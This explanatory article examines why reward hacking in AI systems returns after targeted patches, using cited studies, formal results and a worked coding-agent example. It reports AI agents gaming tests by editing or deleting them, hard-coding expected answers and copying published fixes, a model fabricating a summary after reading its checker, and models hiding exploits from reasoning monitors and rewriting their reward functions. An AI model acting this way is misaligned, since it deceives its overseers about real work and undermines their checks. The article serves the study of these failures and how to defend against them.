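# When AI failures return in new forms after targeted fixes

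## What it means for an AI failure to return after a fix

AI systems sometimes earn a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. For example, a game-playing program might collect points without finishing the game, or a coding assistant might make the tests pass without fixing the bug. Developers usually respond by closing the particular gap that the system used. Sometimes this solves the problem, but sometimes the same unearned result comes back, through the old gap or a new one. People who work on AI safety disagree about what this shows. Some take it as a sign that something is still optimizing for the result, while others think the system has many separate faults, as any large piece of software does.

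A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A company trains a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, by giving it a point whenever a project's automated tests pass. After some training, the agent stops repairing the software and instead deletes failing tests from the test file to get the point. An engineer notices and makes the file read-only. After another week of training, the agent reads the tests to find which inputs they use, then writes a function that returns the expected answers for only those inputs, so the tests pass but the software is still broken.

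The first event showed that an agent could pass these tests without repairing anything. The second shows that the lock left at least one other way to do this, and that passing the tests is still rewarded. It does not show that the lock caused the agent to start hard-coding answers. Perhaps one attempt in a thousand already hard-coded them, and nobody noticed because file editing was so much more common. Or perhaps hard-coding would never have appeared if the file had stayed editable. An engineer who looks only at the latest exploit cannot tell which is true.

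Something close to this happened in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a laboratory study that gave already trained models coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The study varied the models' access to the test files. Making the files read-only stopped models from altering the tests, which was the main way Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. It did not stop them from special-casing the test inputs, or from operator overloading, which means redefining an operation such as "equals" so that a wrong answer counts as right. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The researchers had also recorded special-casing when models had full access to the tests, so the read-only restriction left an existing fault in place and did not necessarily cause a new one.

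### The vocabulary of rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high score. Grace Huckins, writing in MIT Technology Review in August 2026, compares it to training a dog with treats, where the treat is a number. Training changes the policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. One scored attempt is called a rollout, and a training run consists of a great many rollouts.

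*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers commonly build such tasks for coding agents. They take a bug already fixed in a public software project, give the agent the code from before the fix, and check its work with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing the tests is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case a correct repair.

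Designers can seldom avoid proxies. In the computer game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Beginners almost never manage this, so a new policy rewarded only for doing it would learn nothing. Researchers therefore often train on the game's running score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine behavior, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

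When a scoring formula is hard to write, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgments and use it to do the scoring. The reward model can also be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it thought it was grasping the object.

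Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. Specification gaming is a wider term for meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose, and it also covers systems that are not trained by reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some authors use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule.

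A loophole is a gap in a reward, test, environment or rule that makes an unearned result possible, and an exploit is a behavior that uses it. A patch is a change aimed at one observed exploit or loophole, while hardening closes many loopholes, including some that no system has yet used. Recurrence is any return of the failure after a patch. Rediscovery is the return of the same exploit, as would happen if the agent found a way to edit the locked test file. Displacement is a switch to a different exploit that gains the same result, such as hard-coding. How different two exploits can be and still count as one failure is a separate question.

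### Four kinds of fix

Developers can change the reward or the test. In the constructed case, the engineer could draw new test inputs for every rollout, so memorized answers would no longer work. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing new screens. It stayed in front of animated water and flowers because their constant small changes kept earning it reward. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the map.

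They can also remove access, as with the read-only test file and most of the cleanup that coding environments need. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on mixed tasks, reports that models copied published repairs from a project's version history and from leftover copies of the finished code. The fix was to delete those sources and restore protected test files to their original state. Removing access in this way deals with flaws that adjusting the reward would not fix. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work showing that a policy can exploit loopholes in its training environment even when the reward function is correct.

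A third option is to penalize the behavior or train the model on examples of acting otherwise, which depends on detecting the behavior. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that penalties for specific hacking patterns reduce the behavior without ending it. It also reports that when developers build a monitor of the model's written reasoning into the training signal, the model can learn to keep the exploit and leave the evidence out of its reasoning. Retraining also has a mixed record. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, discusses a 2024 experiment in which models rewarded for small exploits went on, in a small fraction of cases, to rewrite their own reward functions. Neither retraining on honest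 behavior nor training for harmlessness removed this behavior, though the review cautions that the experiment's artificial curriculum may not arise naturally.

Finally, developers can instruct or filter the model when it is in use, without changing its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to use the specific exploit available in each of eight test settings. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It dropped almost to zero in a simulated sales job but changed much less in coding tasks. The researchers knew exactly which exploit to forbid, and they point out that someone deploying a model would not.

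Telling a model not to reward hack does not change the reward, so the model can still learn to hack if training continues. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which four models received prompts forbidding reward hacking while the coding reward still favored it. The prompts delayed and reduced reward hacking, but all four models still learned to do it.

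### Three places where the search can happen

A new exploit can replace an old one only if something finds it. The training process can do this, because rollouts vary, a few happen to score by an unintended route, and training makes that route more common. Optimization pressure is the general term for this kind of continued selection or search, whoever or whatever carries it out.

A frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, can also search, but only within a task, by trying things and reasoning about the results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues watched Claude Sonnet 3.7 work through a folder of small jobs, including one to summarize an article from a file that turned out to be empty. The model read the script that would check its work, found that it checked only format, and made up a summary. Nobody had trained it on that folder. Huckins writes in MIT Technology Review that current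 models can devise new approaches as they go, so they could conceivably cheat without ever having received a reward for it.

A failure can also return because an outside person searches for new ways to cause it. Someone who wants a chatbot to give forbidden instructions tries one wording after another until one works, and starts again when the developer blocks it. The model may contribute nothing new at any stage.

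These sources of new exploits are easy to confuse, because training shapes what a frozen model does later. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited its task more often, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, which fits with the heavy use of coding problems in training. But the researchers could not determine how much of the exploiting in leading commercial models came from particular exploits that training had reinforced and how much came from a general style of reasoning. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* speculates that such a style might include persistence, a preference for creative solutions, and a willingness to try approaches that are unlikely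 to work when nothing better is available.

Training pressure alone does not show that the model has a goal. In the constructed case, suppose the repair is too hard for the policy. Before the lock, 900 of every 1,000 rollouts edit the test file and score 1, one hard-codes the answers and also scores 1, and the other 99 score 0, so the average is 0.901. A common family of training methods strengthens a behavior in proportion to how far its score is above the average, so the hard-coding rollout gets a push of 0.099. After the lock, the 900 editing rollouts score 0 and the average drops to 0.001. The hard-coding rollout now gets a push of 0.999, about ten times as strong, and over many rounds the habit can spread through the policy. The training algorithm's comparison of scores is enough to cause this, even if no rollout contains a plan for getting around the lock.

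Exploits also appear in systems that take no actions. Dharna and colleagues describe an image-translation network that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the original photographs from the maps. A map has too little detail for that, so the network learned to hide a nearly invisible copy of the photograph in the map's colors. Rogero mentions a medical model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans but instead learned to recognize scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the recent misbehavior of AI agents stems from this older problem of machine-learning shortcuts.

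Some models may still pursue a score on purpose. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. But that kind of evidence comes from looking at how a model worked on a task, and the return of a failure can't provide it.

### Two readings of a return

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, takes the more worried view. After OpenAI models broke into the website Hugging Face in search of a test answer, he told MIT Technology Review, "At the end of the day, you're sort of playing whack-a-mole." He added that developers push the behavior deeper, and that a smarter model hides it better. The claim that failures move after a fix and the claim that they become harder to see need separate evidence, since an exploit can move and remain just as visible.

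On this reading, a patch removes one route to a failure but leaves the incentive to find another. If unearned passes still score as well as earned ones, selection will keep favoring whatever produces them, and the next exploit should be close to the last, a pattern that safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Rogero writes that agents often escalate when developers close one avenue, moving from leaked answers on the web to the test's source code on GitHub, then to workarounds when GitHub is blocked, then to copies on other sites, and in at least one case to coordinated cyberattacks. He assembles this sequence from reports about different developers' models, so it does not follow one system through a series of patches. One step does come from a single team, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose agents tried other commands after the team blocked certain GitHub commands.

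On the other reading, the later failure exploits a gap that was there before the fix, because a complete specification is hard to write. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, to rule out the flipped block, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block sit squarely on the blue one. A designer can easily forget one such condition, and repairing only the condition that failed last time leaves the others missing. When the Chinese company Xiaomi was developing its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it set a "hack agent" to look for exploits in its coding environments. The agent found many that the developers had never seen during training and that their existing cleanup did not cover. A later exploit of one of these loopholes would have looked like a response to the latest patch, even though the loophole was already there. The team kept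 closing loopholes until the hack agent found none. A more capable model could still find others, since Krakovna and colleagues expect a better algorithm to find intricate solutions that a poorer one misses.

Training pressure does not always produce exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and the researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to elicit any reward hacking. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to the next. In the Pokémon case, one small change to the reward was enough to fix the failure.

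The two readings are compatible, because a search can exploit only loopholes that exist, and a loophole does no harm until something finds it. But they lead engineers to expect different results after the next patch. If separate faults explain the returns, thorough hardening should make them rare, and a new exploit has no particular reason to earn the same reward as the old one. If continuing optimization explains them, the next exploit should earn the same reward, and more training or a more capable model should bring it sooner. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, offers some evidence for each reading. Its developers audited 1,300 attempts by AI agents and found 132 exploits in the submitted work. Their layered defenses caught every exploit, so none earned any reward, but the agents had still submitted them.

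## Why optimization might find a way round each fix, and when it will not

The best-known argument that patches fail one after another is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose a system always picks the option with the highest value of some objective, U. Its programmers see it choose a harmful option, X, and subtract a penalty, P, from the score of everything they recognize as X. The system now maximizes U − P, but U itself is unchanged, so whatever made X score well still counts. An option that closely resembles X but doesn't meet the programmers' description of it will often score almost as well as X did, and the system will choose it instead.

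Yudkowsky's example is a system built to make people happy, which begins by filing documents and telling jokes. After its programmers make it more capable, it considers giving people heroin. They attach a penalty of 100 points to doing so, and it moves on to cocaine. They penalize the other prohibited drugs, and it starts planning research into a drug that is not on the list. When they rule out giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do this, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it willingly. Eventually the system is too capable for anyone to edit, and it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

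In several of these rounds, the system becomes more capable between the patch and the next failure. The patch removes an option and the upgrade adds others, so the sequence alone does not show which change brought the failure back. Yudkowsky claims that the problem recurs each time programmers do both, patching the system and then widening the range of options it can consider.

He expects this only under three conditions. The system must be searching, so that when X is blocked it can find something similar that serves the same end. The domain must also be too rich for the programmers to describe every close relative of X. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, since anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square can substitute for the center. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess is far too large to check, but its rules define a win exactly,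 so nobody has to keep patching how a strong chess program evaluates positions.

The new maximum of U − P is the best option left, and it resembles the banned one, as "nearest" implies, only if similar options earn similar scores. If it is an unrelated trick, the patch still fails, but a programmer who expects the next failure to resemble the last will look in the wrong place.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied on the same page that he accepted the logic. But he expected reasonable people not to build a system that maximizes an explicit objective and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that design looked hopeless to him for many reasons. Yudkowsky suspected that the designs Christiano preferred, in which a system acts to win a person's approval, would also end up maximizing something over a large space of options. Current practice only partly supports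 Christiano's expectation. Developers who reward a coding agent for passing tests, and then close leaks as they find them, are using something fairly close to the design he thought people would avoid.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed a solution. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggested that the robot could treat the patches as examples and infer from them that it should not break vases. He hoped that a system given many unrelated restrictions could likewise infer one that nobody had written down, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He pointed out that even a single patch requires some ability to generalize, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in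 any room and any light.

Learning systems often favor simple rules, which helps in the vase case because "break no vases" is simpler than "break no white vases." But sometimes the simpler rule is wrong even though it fits every example the system has seen. If a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is such a rule. Armstrong worried that a system learning from patches might learn to manipulate the people who write them.

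Yudkowsky objects that the examples will not cover enough. "Poisonous" is one word to a human, but an exact description of which molecules are safe to eat would be enormously complicated, and he thinks "not what we wanted" would take even more detail to describe. A set of examples labeled by people would probably leave some bad options unmarked. Another fair objection, this one to the vase story, is that no competent engineer would write a patch as narrow as "no white vases." This weakens Armstrong's question less, because a broader patch still has limits, and a search can still find options just outside them.

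Patches made during training can also fail because training might reward breaking the general rule even if the policy has learned it, as it did in the multi-agent coding experiments when prompts forbade reward hacking.

### What the formal results establish

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial mathematical answer to whether a designer could write a proxy that needs no patches. It defines a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′). Moving from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the real result worse.

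Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and 2. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the score while lowering the owner's value, so one fix is enough here.

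It was enough because this robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, the repaired proxy fails. It ranks cleaning only the attic, half the time (worth 0.5 to the owner, score 0.5), above always cleaning only the kitchen (worth 1, score 0). Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. Over that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Hacking remains possible even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But they also prove that a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike.

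Language models choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that training can adjust, so the pessimistic case fits them better. For such models, a patched proxy that still differs from what the designers want will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem does not show whether training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition also counts pairs in which training would never find the better policy, such as one where a robot being trained to wash dishes solves climate change instead.

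*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should count behavior as hacking only when the true reward falls below a threshold. A natural threshold is the performance of some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of this kind and proves that, under its theorem's conditions, its corrected reward is not hackable. By this definition, a repair can succeed even if the proxy remains imperfect.

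*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that accurately covers only J of the L attributes of the world that a person cares about, where J is smaller than L. All L attributes compete for limited resources. In one example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality.

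Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so optimization shifts resources toward them, which helps until all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. If optimization continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to 14.1. A designer who notices the loss of diversity might add it to the proxy. Optimization then brings the three listed attributes to about 5.8 each, but the damage shifts to well-being, which is still unlisted and falls to 0. The total is 17.3, still slightly below where the feed began.

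Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does harm under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to matter. They also show that each correction can improve the outcome if the person keeps replacing the proxy with one built on the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system wastes no resources, and it changes the world little between corrections. If the system might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. An engineer who discovers an exploit after a week of training is correcting too slowly for the guarantee to apply.

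Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that a designer can usually patch any one failure after seeing it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They prove a lower bound, of the form D ÷ p, on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D measures how far the required performance lies above what optimizing an arbitrary goal would give. The bound rises as p falls because naming a safe outcome helps little if the agent cannot reach it. If p is one in a million, the designer has to name about a million outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

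The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With p at one in a million, a required performance of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal value of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large bound because, for a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and specifying just one might take terabytes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others or, in a second theorem, nothing about outcomes outside a known cluster of similar ones. Armstrong's proposal depends on the kind of generalization that this assumption limits.

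### How many patches it takes

None of these theorems gives the number of patches a particular failure needs, which depends partly on the reward for honest work. Suppose a coding task has three exploits with average rewards of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, and honest work averages 0.7 because the agent solves the problem 70% of the time. A system that always moves to the option with the highest reward will use each exploit in turn as the previous one is patched, and will do honest work only after all three patches. If honest work averages 0.92, two patches are enough, because the remaining exploit is still open but yields less reward. Two engineers with identical environments could therefore see the failure return a different number of times because one has a better agent.

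A fix can also lower the expected score of every exploit at once. If a monitor catches any exploit with probability d and gives it a score of 0, the best exploit scores 1 − d on average, so honest work that scores 0.7 does better once d exceeds 0.3. For honest work that scores 0.92, the threshold is 0.08. Subtracting a full point from caught attempts lowers these thresholds to 0.15 and 0.04. This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the monitor works equally well on exploits nobody has seen. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also report in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that larger penalties only slowed the search for exploits in their simulated regulations.

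There is good experimental evidence that exploits are more likely to take hold when honest work rarely earns a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on math problems with a second language model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single curly bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The study compared hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones, while the reverse happened in no pair.

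Training compares each answer with the average for its group, which explains the gap. In their method, an accepted answer in a group of eight answers to the same problem gets a push of √(7(1 − q)/8q), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The push is about 1.9 when q is 0.2, as on the hard problems, and about 0.7 when q is 0.64, as on the easy ones. A successful exploit therefore gets a much larger push on problems where honest attempts mostly fail. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

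### Whether training finds the next exploit

An exploit has no effect on training until it appears in a rollout, however high its reward. If each rollout has probability p of containing the exploit, it appears at least once in n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of 400 training steps with 256 rollouts each has 102,400 rollouts. In that run, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should appear about ten times, and the chance that it appears at least once is above 99.99%. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10 million has about a 1% chance of appearing in one such run but a 64% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred such runs, so a patch can hold through one project and fail in a larger one even though nothing new has gone wrong.

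An exploit usually has to appear more than once to take hold. Before Lyu and colleagues intervened, 19 of their model's 174,760 answers, or roughly 1 in 9,000, matched any of the 14 exploit patterns they were tracking. In a full training run of 76,800 answers against a judge known to be vulnerable, the model produced five such answers and no exploit took hold. The patterns that took hold in other runs had earned reward between 234 and 804 times before they did. To make exploits common enough for this to happen, the researchers had to plant them in the model's earlier training examples.

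With the exploits planted, Lyu and colleagues could predict which one would take hold first. They multiplied how often the model produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its exposure. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in only 6 of those runs.

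In four more runs, they imitated a patch by having a rule reject one pattern. Two runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the winner stayed the same. The other two blocked the previous winner, and another pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had, in runs of 300 steps. Predictions recorded before training were correct about the winner in three of the four runs, without using any measure of its similarity to the blocked pattern. Because the rule applied from the first step, the runs show which exploit wins when another is blocked, but not how a policy reacts to losing an exploit it has already learned.

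The formula treats p as fixed, but training changes it. Reward makes an exploit more common, and the winning exploits in the main runs were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate that their starting exposure implied. If practice with one exploit raised the probability of a related one from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, the related exploit would go from unlikely to nearly certain to appear in a run of 102,400 rollouts. The probability can also fall. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted exploits, the one that the judge accepted more often disappeared from the model's answers while the other spread and kept its lead. In three similar runs, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end, without a patch. A model that switches exploits shortly after a fix may therefore have been about to switch anyway.

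*SimHack* (2026) found, across 325 training runs on coding problems, that when a model starts hacking depends on its initial tendency to hack, the training recipe and chance. More rollouts per problem made hacking start sooner, as expected from the sampling argument, and giving the model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

These experiments cover simple exploits in fairly short runs, and Lyu and colleagues used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model does not have to find an exploit by chance. If it reads the script that checks its work, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with its folder of small jobs, it can go from never producing an exploit to producing it on purpose within a single task.

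### Where recurrence should end

Some environments have few loopholes, and patching can remove all the ones that a search like that of *MiMo-V2.6*'s hack agent finds. Other environments start in much worse condition. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run. One environment showed agents the names of hidden tests, and another kept the correct repair in its version history.

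A fix can also cover a whole family of exploits. For example, using new test inputs for every rollout blocks memorized answers and leaves no close variant for the search to find. Arbital recommends going further, with designers listing the strategies a system may use instead of patching out those it may not. A system limited to approved strategies has fewer alternatives when one is blocked, but it also loses any good solution the designers did not think of.

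Finally, developers can stop the optimization. Marklund and colleagues model this by charging a policy for moving away from a harmless starting point. They prove that, however little a designer can convey about the true reward, some proxy with a limited amount of optimization does better than the starting point, as long as the starting policies they treat as equally good are not in fact all equal. Developers approximate this by ending training early or by keeping the policy close to the original model. Experimenters who optimize against learned reward models similarly see true quality rise for a while and then fall. If the Qwen developers are right that no fixed reward stays effective, stopping optimization or replacing the reward will be a routine part of training. Stopping training does not prevent the frozen model from searching within a task, and it does not restrain an outside attacker.

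### What each explanation predicts after a patch

A failure may return for reasons other than continued selection. A narrow patch may have missed a slight variation of the same exploit. The new failure may also be an unrelated fault. For example, the *Avalon-M1* fixes addressed problem sets with empty task descriptions and tasks with missing reference programs, neither of which had to be found through optimization. Or developers may have improved their monitoring and begun to notice a failure that was already there.

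The model may also have changed. Rogero writes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in models' hacking rates, because the comparisons do not separate scale from training, prompting and the choice of tasks. It also asks researchers who report reward hacking to state whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

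Several of these causes can operate at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should follow the patch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued selection | A different exploit earns the same reward and spreads as training continues. It spreads faster where honest work pays badly. | The new exploit earns full reward in many rollouts and does not spread. |
| A narrow patch | A slight variation of the old exploit works at once, even in a frozen model. | The patch also stops the variations, and the failure returns by an unrelated route. |
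| Many unrelated faults | New failures appear at a steady rate in scattered places, and many of them earn no reward. | New failures cluster around the same reward soon after each patch. |
| Better detection | Reports increase, but the new monitor finds the same behavior at the same rate in logs from before the patch. | The old logs contain no such behavior. |
| A more capable model | The failure returns when a new model arrives, and the older model still cannot find the route. | The older model finds the same route in the same number of attempts. |
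| An outside attacker | The failure returns under hostile inputs, at a rate that follows the attackers' effort, while ordinary use stays clean. | The failure appears in ordinary use, with nobody trying to cause it. |

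## When a new exploit counts as the same failure

Those predictions assume that an engineer can tell a slight variation of an exploit from a different exploit, and both from an unrelated fault. A log of failures isn't enough to make these distinctions, so someone has to decide what two exploits must have in common to count as the same failure. Every recurrence rate depends on that decision. Two exploits could share the visible behavior, the loophole, the unearned result, or a tendency that the model learned.

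### Four criteria

Visible behavior is the easiest to compare. An engineer needs only a transcript or a list of the files the agent changed, and a program can often check these. But the same action can have different causes. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems in a folder where they could easily cheat, and one of the detectors flagged any change to the test files. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Google's Gemini CLI altered the tests to cheat once. It also deleted them five times after its solution had passed, probably because training had taught it to clean up its own test files. Counting by visible behavior alone would give six cases of tampering instead of one.

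To tell whether two exploits use the same loophole, an engineer has to explain why each one works. One practical test is to apply a single fix to a copy of the environment, replay both exploits and see whether both stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, for example, hiding the tests stopped several kinds of cheating at once, which suggests that they all depended on access to the tests. But a drastic fix can stop unrelated exploits too. Removing all of the agent's tools would make every exploit seem to share a loophole, so the fix has to leave the agent able to do the task honestly.

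Comparing exploits by their unearned results requires both the score and an independent check of the work, such as hidden tests or a human reviewer. If an environment offers only one reward, this criterion treats even unrelated exploits as the same failure, because every successful exploit earns that reward. It also misses attempts that earn no reward. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of Gabor and colleagues' 145 fair problems, but two of those solutions failed the visible tests.

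A shared tendency is the hardest to establish. It means that learning one exploit made the model more likely to use another. To test for this, an engineer could take copies of the model from before and after it learned to edit tests, and put both in an environment where the only available exploit is copying a published fix. If the earlier copy did this in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the later one in 60, and training had never rewarded copying, that would be evidence that the two exploits are connected. It would not be conclusive, because training may also have made the model better at searching through files, so that it found the published fix more often without being more inclined to cheat.

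Developers rarely have such a comparison. Inferring the tendency from the sequence of failures instead is circular if the aim is to learn why failures return, because it treats the return as evidence for the tendency while relying on that tendency to count the new failure as a return.

### One sequence, several counts

The hypothetical coding agent from earlier edited its tests and, after an engineer locked the test file, hard-coded the answers. Suppose the engineer then draws new test inputs for every rollout, and a week later the agent is searching the project's version history for the published fix and copying it. The table shows whether each exploit that followed a patch matches an earlier failure.

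| Criterion | Hard-coding, after the file lock | Copying the fix, after the new inputs | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same visible behavior | No. The agent wrote special cases and left the tests alone. | No. The agent searched old versions of the project. | 0 |
| Same loophole, described narrowly | No. The agent used readable, unchanging test inputs, not a writable file. | No. The agent used a leftover history. | 0 |
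| Same loophole, described as "the agent can read the answers" | No. Test editing required write access. | Yes. It matches hard-coding. | 1 |
| Same result, described as "the tests pass and the software is still broken" | Yes | No. The copied fix works. | 1 |
| Same result, described as "the tests pass and the agent did not work out the repair" | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Same learned tendency | Unknown without a before-and-after comparison | Unknown without a before-and-after comparison | 0 to 2 |

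The count ranges from zero to two, although the agent is the same in every row. The wording matters almost as much as the criterion. A copied fix gives the customer working software, so someone who cares only whether the software works would say the second patch succeeded. Someone training the agent to repair new bugs would say it failed, because the agent is earning rewards for looking up answers that won't exist for a new bug.

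Whether a new exploit counts as the same failure depends on what the patch was meant to achieve. Hard-coding does not refute an engineer's claim that the agent can no longer edit the test file, but both later exploits refute the claim that passing the tests now shows real repair work.

### Variants and incomplete patches in software security

Security researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days (software flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available), began publishing yearly reviews that compare new zero-days with earlier ones. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to closely related flaws (variants). An incorrect patch leaves room for rediscovery,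 while a patch that is correct but not comprehensive leaves room for displacement.

Both problems appeared in JScript, the old script engine in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. JScript's garbage collector, which frees memory the program no longer needs, failed to keep track of certain variables, so an attacker could make it free memory that a script was still using. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four flaws of this type. Google attributed all four exploits to the same group, which used the same method each time. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw didn't work, and Stone reports that the original demonstration code still ran after it. The next patch fixed that flaw and a variant that used a different function. The group then exploited another variant, which differed in how the script referred to the variable.

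Most of these are new flaws if we compare the exact variable and function, but they are a single flaw that Microsoft kept failing to fix if we compare the underlying mistake. The second description is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what needs to change.

Root-cause analysis looks for the underlying flaw instead of the path that one exploit took. Stone (2022) recommends following it with variant analysis, a search for similar flaws elsewhere, and patch analysis, which compares the proposed fix with the root cause. In one iOS case, a fix checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum, and attackers exploited the missing check. Engineers can apply the same methods to training environments. If an agent copies a repair from version history, the root cause may be that its workspace contains the answer. Variant analysis would then mean searching for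 other copies, such as the leftover finished code that *Maco-RL*'s developers found.

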